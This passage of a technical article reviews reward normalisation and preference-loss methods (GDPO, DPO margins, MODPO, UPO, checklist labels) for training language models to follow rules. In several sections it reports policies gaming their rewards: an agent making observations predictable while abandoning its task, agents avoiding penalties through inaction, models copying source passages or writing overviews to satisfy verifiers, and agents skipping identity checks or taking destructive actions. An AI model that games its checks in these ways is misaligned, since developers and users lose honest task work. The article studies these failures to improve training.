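GDPO also leaves some outputs tied. When two of three outputs earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case.

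### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on calling software tools, mathematics and coding. In the tool-calling test, one reward scored the calls from −3 to 3 and the other checked whether the response had the required format. The tool-calling results are averages over five runs. AIME is a mathematics competition, and responses over 4,000 tokens count as too long.

| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
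|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, 7B, length reward only for correct answers | Accuracy | 55.4% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
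| | Too long | 85.6% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure in the table, but not in every test. With the 7B model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics benchmarks. In coding with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same number of test cases, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

The researchers also tried to favour correctness by lowering the weight of the length reward. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the number. Joint normalisation can explain part of this for GRPO, but GDPO showed the same pattern. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, as the table's last two rows show. This removed the incentive to write short wrong answers and, with GDPO, raised accuracy above the starting model's.

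If answers earn the rule reward only when their quality is high enough, a safe but mediocre answer earns nothing for being safe, so a developer should be careful about using this design for a safety rule. Ye and colleagues instead make the quality reward depend on the rule. A caption earns its score for language quality only if its length is within a set range of a reference caption's length. They chose this over a penalty that grows with the difference in length, which they argue would fix the length too early and limit exploration.

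In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested normalisation with two very different rewards, one for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question and one for confidence in each token. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times larger than the agreement reward's. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 46.5% after 280 steps, compared with 67.2% when they normalised each reward separately.

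That gap is large, but it comes from one run of each version. Separate normalisation also did not prevent collapse by itself. Both versions also penalised the tokens most responsible for making the policy too predictable. Without that penalty, accuracy under separate normalisation fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

### Rare failures get large advantages

A drawback of separate normalisation is that it penalises rare violations heavily, even when the raw penalty is small. Suppose seven of eight outputs comply. The mean verdict is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the failing output's rule advantage is $-0.875/0.33 \approx -2.65$, while each of the others gets 0.38. If the developer scales the raw penalty down to 0.1 or 0.001, the failing output's deviation from the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so its advantage stays at −2.65. Only the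 weight $w$, which is applied after normalisation, can reduce it. Under joint normalisation with a penalty of 0.1 and a preference spread of 0.2, the failure would contribute only about −0.43.

The strong push is useful against a rare and serious violation, but it does harm when the verifier is wrong. Suppose every output complies, but the verifier mistakenly rejects 5% of them, independently of one another. In groups of eight, 28% would then contain exactly one rejection, and the rejected output would get a rule advantage of −2.65. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if the verifier tends to reject a particular kind of compliant output, training will make that kind rarer.

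### When a small reward takes over

A reward can also cause trouble when it is tiny compared with the main reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent earned 10 for completing its task and 0 for failing. Wang added a reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, this added reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction score since the previous step, so it totaled at most 0.1 over an episode.

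The limit offers no protection in a group where every attempt fails. The main reward is then the same for all of them, so the differences come from the small reward (and from a small penalty for invalid actions). Let $s_i$ be attempt $i$'s prediction score. If the prediction reward causes most of the spread, the advantage is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

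The weight cancels. However small it is, the agent gets a full-strength incentive to make its observations predictable.

All eleven runs that kept this reward with GRPO's standard normalisation failed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy rose to 100% while task success fell to about zero. Reducing the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which minds try to minimise surprise. Such a mind should want to sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens.

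Wang then changed one part of the training at a time, using a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Task success late in training |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, standard normalisation | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, standard normalisation | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, groups with only failures dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, normalised separately | 31.2% |
| Prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 51.6% |
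| No prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no benefit. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of the same variance, and success fell to 23.4% rather than to zero. Amplified noise was thus enough to slow learning, but the full collapse seems to require a reward that the policy can learn to raise. Most of these results come from single runs with a quarter of the usual training budget.

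Liu and colleagues found almost the opposite in their tool-calling test. When they removed the division, the 1.5B model's accuracy hardly changed, but the model never learned the required format and scored 0% on it. The results probably differ because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a small reward whether it is worth learning, like the format rule, or not, like the prediction reward. This would also explain why separate normalisation helped Liu and colleagues and hurt Wang's agent. Model size may matter too. Ge and colleagues found that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation helped a 1.5B model in mathematics but made no statistically detectable difference at 7B.

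Preference rewards are rarely tied exactly, so the rule weight rarely cancels completely. But it nearly does in the earlier example, where the preference spread is 0.02 and the rule weight is 0.1. Before training, a developer can sample groups of outputs and compare the spreads of the two rewards on each prompt. A minor formatting rule could dominate the combined reward on prompts where the preference scores are nearly equal.

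### Penalties and the inaction trap

The surest way for an agent to avoid breaking rules is to do nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the *inaction trap* and study how to avoid it in training. Their main reward is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the agent completes its task. An agent that phones a bank for a customer might succeed more often by calling repeatedly or skipping a required identity check, and the outcome reward would not discourage either.

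Li and Shi add a penalty for each step that breaks a rule. A program checks the situation and the agent's action, and applies the penalty to that action's tokens. It also gives credit when the agent does something a rule requires, such as checking a precondition. They normalise these step rewards separately from the outcome reward, much as GDPO does, and then combine them. The step rewards vary even in a group where every attempt fails, so the agent still gets a training signal.

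In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained on outcomes alone broke rules in nearly every episode. The combined method reduced violations to near zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while keeping task success high. Li and Shi also trained a 4B model on TerminalBench, where agents issue real commands to a computer. Over five runs, destructive actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from 4 to about 13 per episode, so the agent had not become passive. But it completed only about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% under the outcome reward alone. With success rates this low, it's unclear from this test whether a capable agent would keep its success rate.

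Li and Shi propose four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes produces the compliant action, if necessary by showing it examples first, and choose a target that it cannot easily game.

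Their ablation starts from the outcome reward and adds parts of the method. With the outcome reward alone, agents succeeded often but committed many violations. Adding the penalty without the credit and the example demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. The full method, which also reduced the step rewards once agents complied, did so consistently across five runs. The ablation supports the third rule and the first half of the fourth, while the evidence for the others comes from separate experiments.

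Li and Shi trained a 30B model to prove theorems with a penalty for each invalid proof step and no outcome reward. Success fell to about zero in all three runs. When they added a credit for progress, one run reached 100% success, but the other two still collapsed. Three reward schemes without a penalty avoided collapse in every run. This penalty was an especially bad choice because invalid steps are a normal part of searching for a proof.

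An outcome reward may not always prevent the trap. In airline customer service, the researchers tried generic rules, such as confirming before making a change, that had little to do with whether the agent solved the customer's problem. The agent soon stopped making the risky calls that the job required. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures prevented this, but on average did no better than the outcome reward alone.

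The need for examples is clearest in a task where the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even when instructed to. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed, as expected, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is zero. One demonstration was enough for the agent to learn the task and succeed on new versions.

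Li and Shi examined the danger of gaming by comparing coded penalties with verdicts from the language model they were training. The model caught every violation, and about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Agents trained on its verdicts never completed the task. With coded penalties, violations were less than half as frequent, but average success was only 0.33. The standard deviation was 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give, so the comparison is weak support for preferring coded penalties in general.

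### What carries over to preference rewards

An outcome reward often gives every attempt in a group the same score, whereas a preference reward model usually gives each output a different one. A chatbot developer therefore has less need for a rule reward to supply a training signal. The inaction trap still applies, because if the only reward is a penalty for judgmental refusals, a policy can avoid it by writing almost nothing or by complying with the malware request. The preference reward has to supply the incentive to write helpful, well-written answers. Under joint normalisation, a dominant rule reward weakens that incentive while the policy is learning to avoid the penalty.

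Pairing penalties with credits is riskier for a chatbot. As the earlier comparison of rewards and penalties showed, a credit for polite refusals favours refusing over answering, so it should apply only to requests the model ought to refuse. Training on initial examples carries over to chatbots more directly. Mu and colleagues trained their policy on ideal refusals before PPO, so the rule reward had compliant outputs to reinforce. None of the experiments on normalisation or step penalties in this section used a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the size of these effects in ordinary preference training remains unmeasured.

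## Changing the margin in the preference loss instead

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so its training produces no new outputs to which a developer could add a rule reward. The verifier can still judge the two outputs in each pair, and its verdicts can enter the loss as a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - m(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big]$$

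With $m = 0$ this is plain DPO, which gives every pair a loss of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.5 at the start of training. A margin of 2 raises that initial weight to 0.88, and a margin of −2 lowers it to 0.12. The margin therefore changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction, and every pair still raises the winner's implicit reward relative to the loser's.

### What sets the margin

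The simplest margin is a constant. SLiC, an early method, trains the model to give the winner a log-probability that exceeds the loser's by a fixed amount, and SimPO does the same with log-probabilities averaged over each output's length. A constant cannot express a rule, because it is the same whichever output wins. It also exaggerates the labellers' preferences. In the earlier example of four refusals, the judgmental A has a preference reward of 2 and the compliant B has 1, so people would prefer A 73% of the time. With a constant margin of 2 on every comparison, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by about 2.6 instead of 1.

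Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, made the margin depend on how much better the winner is. Their method, ODPO, sets

$$m = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is a score from a classifier or a human rater, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the main experiments $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1.

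The logarithm is negative for differences below 1, so pairs with close scores get a negative margin. In a test on film reviews, the classifier scored negative reviews from 0 to 0.5 and positive ones from 1.5 to 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore got a margin of −0.7 or lower, and two with opposite sentiments got a margin between 0 and 0.7. ODPO seems to have worked there largely by reducing the influence of pairs with close scores.

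Amini and colleagues trained models with ODPO and DPO at many values of $\beta$ and plotted each run's reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. They then calculated each method's share of the *Pareto front*, the runs that no other run beats on both measures. When they steered GPT-2 Large toward positive reviews, ODPO's share was 100% with 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs and 66% with 7,500. When they reduced the toxicity of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, ODPO's share was 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. With the two smaller toxicity datasets, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half.

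The third task was summarising Reddit posts, with margins based on people's scores on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% differs clearly from an even split.

In all three tasks, the output with the higher score also won the pair, so the margin never contradicted the label. These results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when labellers prefer outputs that break the rule.

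*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the margin during training to limit the damage from noisy labels. Its method, γ-PO, chooses each pair's margin to minimise the loss plus a penalty for spreading the margins unevenly. Lowering a margin always lowers the loss, but it helps most on pairs in which the winner trails or barely leads, so those pairs get small margins and clear pairs get large ones. Added to SimPO, the method raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the raw win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, Mistral-7B improved from 20.7% to 22.9%.

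γ-PO uses the policy's own implicit rewards to decide which pairs are clear, without a verifier. If the policy has already learned to favour judgmental refusals, γ-PO would treat a win for A as clear and give it a larger margin.

### A margin from the combined reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived a margin that pursues the same target as an added reward. Their method is multi-objective direct preference optimization, or MODPO. The derivation follows DPO's but starts from the target for the preference reward $r$ plus the rule reward $\lambda v$, where $v$ is again the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. Solving for the preference reward gives

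$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\,v(x,y) + \beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$$

As in DPO, the last term cancels within each pair, and the Bradley–Terry model then produces the margin loss with

$$m(x,y_w,y_l) = \lambda\,\big(v(x,y_w) - v(x,y_l)\big)$$

The margin is $\lambda$ if only the winner follows the rule and $-\lambda$ if only the loser does. If the verifier accepts both or rejects both, the margin is zero and the loss for that pair is the same as in DPO.

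Zhou and colleagues weight the preferences by $w$ and the rule by $1-w$. In the notation used here, $\lambda = (1-w)/w$ and the KL penalty has strength $\beta/w$. The lowest $w$ in their rule experiments, 0.1, gives a rule weight of $\lambda = 9$. But it also makes the KL penalty ten times as strong, so the odds of an accepted output against a rejected one grow by a factor of $e^{0.9/\beta}$ rather than $e^{9/\beta}$.

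To see that the optimum matches, suppose people compare outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ again and again, and $y_1$ wins a share $P = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ of the time. Write $d$ for the lead of $y_1$ in implicit reward and $m_{12}$ for $\lambda(v_1 - v_2)$. When $y_2$ wins, both the lead and the margin change sign, so the average loss is

$$-P\,\log\sigma(d - m_{12}) \;-\; (1-P)\,\log\sigma(m_{12} - d)$$

It reaches its minimum when $\sigma(d - m_{12}) = P$, which means

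$$d = r_1 - r_2 + \lambda\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

This lead is the same as in the target for the summed reward. If comparisons connect all the outputs to a prompt, directly or through a chain, they determine the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities, and the policy that minimises the loss is also the target of PPO or GRPO. This requires unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a policy flexible enough to represent the answer. The verifier's mistakes have the same effect under both methods, so D, the sneering refusal that the verifier accepts, gains exactly as much as it would from an added reward.

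No reward added to individual outputs would produce the margins of ODPO with a logarithm, because the logarithm of a difference between two scores is not itself a difference between two scores.

### What MODPO achieved

Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with PPO on the weighted sum of the rewards. The first task was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using 10,000 pairs with separate labels for the two qualities. When known reward models generated the labels, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as PPO's. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and PPO slightly better on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that harmlessness is easy to find through reinforcement learning because a policy only has to refuse.

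The second task is closer to explicit rules. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered questions from a passage of Wikipedia text. One classifier checked for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and another for wrong or unverifiable facts. Each gave +1 for every error-free part of a sentence and −1 for every part with an error. A third model scored completeness. Zhou and colleagues took the margins directly from these three models and trained on ordinary preference pairs. At a similar KL divergence, MODPO did better than PPO with each of the three scoring models.

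They also trained on the three rule rewards without preference information. They assigned the winner of each pair at random, so the margin was the only systematic influence. MODPO again did better than PPO.

Training one policy with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for PPO, and 9.4 on the question-answering task, compared with 34.0. These figures exclude any time spent training the margin's reward model, which a developer can train once and reuse for every weight.

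The savings do not offset a weakness in the question-answering results. The models that supplied the margins also scored the finished policies, so an answer they overrated in training would also have been overrated in the test. With a low weight on preferences, some policies learned to copy passages from the source text. Copying avoids invented facts and leaves little out, but someone who asks a question is unlikely to want a copied passage.

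### When labellers prefer the output that breaks the rule

The matching optimum holds on average over many labels, but a single label can have a very different effect, as A and B show. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, and suppose the labeller picked A. The winner breaks the rule and the loser follows it, so the margin is −2. At the start of training the pair's weight is $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, compared with 0.5 under plain DPO. The pair has much less influence because of the rule, but updating on it still makes A more likely relative to B.

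If this is the only label, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows and never reaches a minimum. A larger $\lambda$ slows the movement toward A but doesn't reverse it. By contrast, the summed reward is 2 for A and 3 for B, so reinforcement learning moves toward B.

The comparisons that B wins reverse the direction, because their margin is +2 and their weight is 0.88. Out of 100 comparisons, A would win about 73 and B about 27. The push toward A is then $73 \times 0.12 \approx 8.7$, and the push toward B is $27 \times 0.88 \approx 23.8$. The policy moves toward B from the first step, although B lost most of the comparisons. It stops when the log-ratio of A to B, relative to the reference model, is $1 - \lambda = -1$. B is then about twice as likely as A, as it is under an added reward with the same $\lambda$.

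The minority labels matter because they show how strong the preference is. Before training, a margin of $-\lambda$ amounts to assuming that people prefer A 88% of the time, since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. The policy moves toward B only if the data show a weaker preference than that, which a single label for A cannot do.

Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so evidence of how often labellers prefer one kind of response has to come from similar pairs. A network trained on thousands of prompts can learn that labellers prefer judgmental refusals 73% of the time, even if no pair occurs twice. The margin loss has difficulty when labellers almost always choose the response that violates the rule. If they choose it every time, no finite $\lambda$ in the margin loss reverses the preference. An added reward still can, because a trained reward model returns a finite score, which a large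 enough $\lambda$ outweighs.

### Is DPO equivalent to reinforcement learning at all?

The difference between one label and many also bears on a recent challenge to DPO itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pursue the same objective only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\,\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

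The condition is that the ideal policy makes each winner more likely than the loser it beat. Suppose the reference model makes the loser ten times as likely, and the winner's reward is higher by $\beta$. The ideal policy multiplies the winner's relative odds by 2.7, which still leaves the loser 3.7 times as likely. RLHF stops there, because moving further would add more KL penalty than reward. DPO keeps raising the winner's relative odds, but the policy can still favour the loser for a long time after the loss has fallen, while the gradient weakens.

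The examples are sound, but the condition does not determine whether the two methods agree. Setting the margin to zero in the average loss above shows that, when some labels favour each output, DPO's minimum is exactly the RLHF optimum, whichever output the reference model favours. With a single label, DPO's lead grows without limit even if the condition holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO is valid in every case, and they attribute the disagreement to DPO's optimum going to infinity, which happens because the labels all favour the same output.

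They found that the condition failed for 45.5% of UltraFeedback pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model's log-probabilities for the two outputs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 47, while the reward term averaged only 0.2. Some of that spread probably reflects length, since a longer text nearly always has a lower total probability, so a policy that makes a winner less likely than a shorter loser is not necessarily bad.

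A poor reference model seems to hurt DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged one by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.2%. Their own method, constrained preference optimization, adds a positive margin to every pair, with a larger margin when the reference model assigns the two outputs low probability. It reached 27.6% with the same damaged reference model. With an undamaged reference model and a different judge, it led DPO by much less, 26.6% to 25.1%.

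That remedy can work against a developer's rule because it is meant to make every preferred output more likely than the rejected one. When a labeller has preferred the judgmental refusal, the developer wants the other output to be more likely, but a positive margin on that pair favours the refusal.

### Does MODPO break down?

Badrinath and colleagues make a stronger objection to MODPO, arguing that it "degenerates completely" when the auxiliary reward (here, the rule reward) contradicts the preference labels and is large enough to dominate them. The gradient from each pair still raises the likelihood of the preferred output, but its weight tends to zero, so gradient descent can no longer train the policy toward the objective.

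Both observations are correct for a pair such as A over B, which has a weight of 0.007 at $\lambda = 5$. But the objection leaves out comparisons that B won, which have a weight of 0.993 at the same $\lambda$. If the data contain enough of these, the loss has the optimum the developer wants and a strong gradient toward it. The objection holds for a dataset in which the violation wins every time.

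Zhou and colleagues' run with random labels is evidence that the method does not break down completely when labels conflict with the margin. Where two outputs differed in their rule reward, about half the labels would have contradicted the margin, and the method still did better than PPO.

MODPO did perform badly in Badrinath and colleagues' experiments, but a vanishing gradient may not be the cause. Their auxiliary reward weighted safety at 0.95 and reading level at 0.05, each scored from 0 to 1. If this reward entered the margin without further scaling, no margin could exceed 1 in size, no pair's starting weight could fall below 0.27, and reading level could change a margin by at most 0.05. The preferred answer was harder to read than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs, so the labels did not consistently favor easier or harder text. A margin that was too small explains the lack of progress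 on reading level better than a vanishing gradient does.

### A separate term for the rule

Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), which Badrinath and colleagues propose instead, leaves the preference loss alone and adds a second term that needs no pairs. The combined quantity to maximise is

$$J_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big(R(x,y) - V(x)\big)\Big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

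Here $J_{\text{pref}}$ is the negative of a loss such as DPO's, $R$ is the auxiliary reward, and $V$ is a small network's estimate of the typical auxiliary reward for the prompt. The second term is ordinary training on example answers, with each answer weighted in proportion to the exponential of its reward. It comes from training the policy to match the distribution that would be ideal for the auxiliary reward alone.

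With the verdicts and $\lambda = 2$ from the refusal example, B, C and D would each count 7.4 times as much as A. All four still appear as examples to imitate, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so the second term on its own would lower A from 40% to 8%. Its advantage over a margin is that it would do this even if every labeller had preferred A. As usual, the verifier's mistake would also raise D, here from 10% to 15%.

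The sum of two such terms does not generally give the target for the summed rewards. Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, the preference reward favours the first by 1, the rule reward favours it by 2, and $\beta$ is 1. With an added reward or a MODPO margin, the target log-ratio relative to the reference model is 3. With unmodified DPO as the first term, UPO's two terms have separate optima at 1 and 2, so the optimum of their combination lies between 1 and 2, at a point that depends on the weight $\gamma$.

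Badrinath and colleagues tested UPO on five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. For the preference term they used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. A toxicity classifier provided the safety scores. The table shows averages over the five models. The first column is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the dataset's preferred answer. The second column, computed on the most unsafe 10% of test prompts, is the share of safety categories in which the classifier scored the model's answer as worse than the dataset's preferred answer by more than a tiny tolerance. The paper's ± figures, which are standard errors or intervals, are about 2 points in both columns.

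| Method | Preferred by GPT-4 | Less safe than dataset answer | Readability reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 0.31 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 0.32 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 0.27 |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 0.51 |
| Offline PPO, preferences only | 31.7% | 36.6% | 0.40 |
| Offline PPO with the auxiliary reward | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.41 |

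UPO improved greatly on KTO, the method it builds on, while MODPO hardly improved on DPO. UPO and MODPO are not directly comparable because their preference losses differ, although Badrinath and colleagues report that UPO also works with DPO.

UPO's gains over the starting model are smaller, with safety up 8 points and readability practically unchanged. Preference training had made the answers less safe and harder to read, and UPO mostly prevented that. Training on the dataset's answers might prevent it even if every answer had the same weight, since it keeps the policy close to ordinary text. The table doesn't include KTO combined with an unweighted version of the second term, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rule scores.

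The last two rows also weaken the case against margins. Offline PPO, a version of PPO that trains on existing answers, uses no margin and also gained nothing from the auxiliary reward. Fewer than 5% of the training answers were unsafe, so every method had few violations to learn from.

UPO's second term adds at most 0.4% to the training time. The same classifier supplied the safety reward and measured the result, as in the question-answering test of MODPO, so some of the 8 points may come from answers that exploit the classifier's errors.

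### Choosing between a margin and an added reward

The two approaches have the same optimum but differ in how they reach or miss it. The last column distinguishes what researchers have measured from what follows from the formulas.

| | Margin on fixed pairs | Reward on sampled outputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 4.0 and 9.4 GPU hours | 13.8 and 34.0 GPU hours | Measured by Zhou and colleagues |
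| Verifier calls | Two per pair, reusable | One per sampled output | Inferred |
| Violations it can correct | Those in the pairs, and similar ones | Those the policy produces | Inferred |
| Labellers always prefer the violation | No finite $\lambda$ reverses it | A large enough $\lambda$ reverses it | Inferred |
| Verifier error on a known output | Same shift in the optimum | Same shift in the optimum | Inferred |
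| Newly found verifier errors | No direct reward for them | Direct reward for them | Inferred |

Random misses by the verifier do similar damage under both approaches. Suppose the verifier misses one in five judgmental refusals, and the policy cannot predict which ones. With $\lambda = 2$, the target log-ratio of A to B with an added reward is −0.6 instead of −1, while the margin loss is minimized at about −0.5.

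The fixed pairs offer some protection against the verifier's systematic errors. In reinforcement learning, the policy may happen to produce a sneering refusal like D, receive the full rule reward and then produce more of them. A margin loss gives no such feedback, since the verifier judges only the outputs in the dataset. The developer can also check those verdicts by hand before training starts, and the policy cannot change them. But if the dataset already contains outputs like D, the policy can learn to associate sneering with a favourable margin. The policies that copied Wikipedia passages show that a model can learn an easy way to satisfy a verifier without sampling any outputs during training.

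A margin based on fixed training pairs also leaves policy drift undetected. On the small Pythia models, Badrinath and colleagues found that DPO and KTO often produced answers more than five to ten times as long as the starting model's. The training pairs contained nothing like these answers, so the margin could not have penalised a rule violation far into one. A verifier that scores fresh samples might have caught it.

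No experiment described here trained the same model on the same rule, once with a margin and once with an added reward, and then had people or an independent judge count the violations that the verifier missed. The claim that fixed pairs reduce exploitation is therefore an inference from how the two methods work. The evidence for the saving in GPU hours is stronger, though it comes from 7-billion-parameter models and a comparison with PPO rather than GRPO.

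## Using the verifier to label the preference pairs

When a labeller prefers the judgmental refusal A to the compliant B, a margin can only weaken that pair's effect on training. To reverse that effect, a developer can use the verifier to choose the preferred output, then train with an ordinary preference loss. The developer can use the verifier to rank new outputs that nobody has compared, as some developers of video models do with physics scores, or to replace existing human labels.

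### Ranking outputs with a checklist

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used no human comparisons in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although it trains the model with DPO on fixed pairs.

They began with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then used these answers to list the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. For "make a sentence with 'dense'", the questions are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). With the full method, the trained policy met every constraint in 75.3% of FollowBench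 tests, compared with 72.8% when the larger model wrote checklists from the instructions alone, without the sample answers.

The researchers turned the checklists into preference pairs as follows:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers to each instruction.
2. The 72B model scores each answer on each criterion from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the researchers take the average.
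3. If code can check the criterion exactly, a program adds a verdict of 0 or 100, which they average with the model's score.
4. The weighted average over all criteria gives the answer's total.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single criterion. The answer with the higher total becomes the preferred one.

Combining code with a judge helps when one of them is wrong. The policy once produced fragments of several languages when asked to translate a greeting into Spanish. The coded check gave this text a score of 100. The 72B model also gave it 100 without a checklist, but gave it 0 with one.

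In early runs, the policy sometimes satisfied the checklist by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and suit its context, and gave this requirement a weight of 100.

The experiment compared checklists with other ways of labelling preference pairs from the same policy. FollowBench, InFoBench and IFEval test explicit constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure general quality. All figures are percentages.

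| Source of the labels | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | IFEval, strict | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, four fixed qualities | 72.6 | 80.0 | 69.1 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
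| 72B judge, one overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklist labels gave the best results on all three tests of explicit constraints, though the gain on strict IFEval is negligible. On general quality, the Skywork labels did better, so the paper's title holds for following instructions and not for everything people want from an answer. (The 72.6 in the fourth row may be a misprint, since the scores for the five difficulty levels behind it average 70.1.)

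The row with one overall score is the most informative comparison, because the same model also judged each answer 25 times. Training on its labels left the policy 8 points behind the one trained on checklist labels on InFoBench. The runs also differ in their use of code and in how the researchers selected pairs, but code explains little of the gap, since checklist labels still reached 73.8% on FollowBench without it. Finer comparisons are unreliable. For example, removing the coded checks raised compliance with format constraints from 64.0% to 68.7%, although format is what code checks best.

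Checklists of this kind are poorly suited to a developer's own rules. In the safety category of RewardBench, checklist scores picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The criteria come from the user's instruction, so a checklist for the malware request might well include a check that the code runs. The developer would have to add the rule against malware to every list, as the researchers did with their requirement about directness.

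The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring the answers took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while the DPO training took about 3. With five scores per criterion instead of 25, the scoring took 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

### What an ordering leaves out

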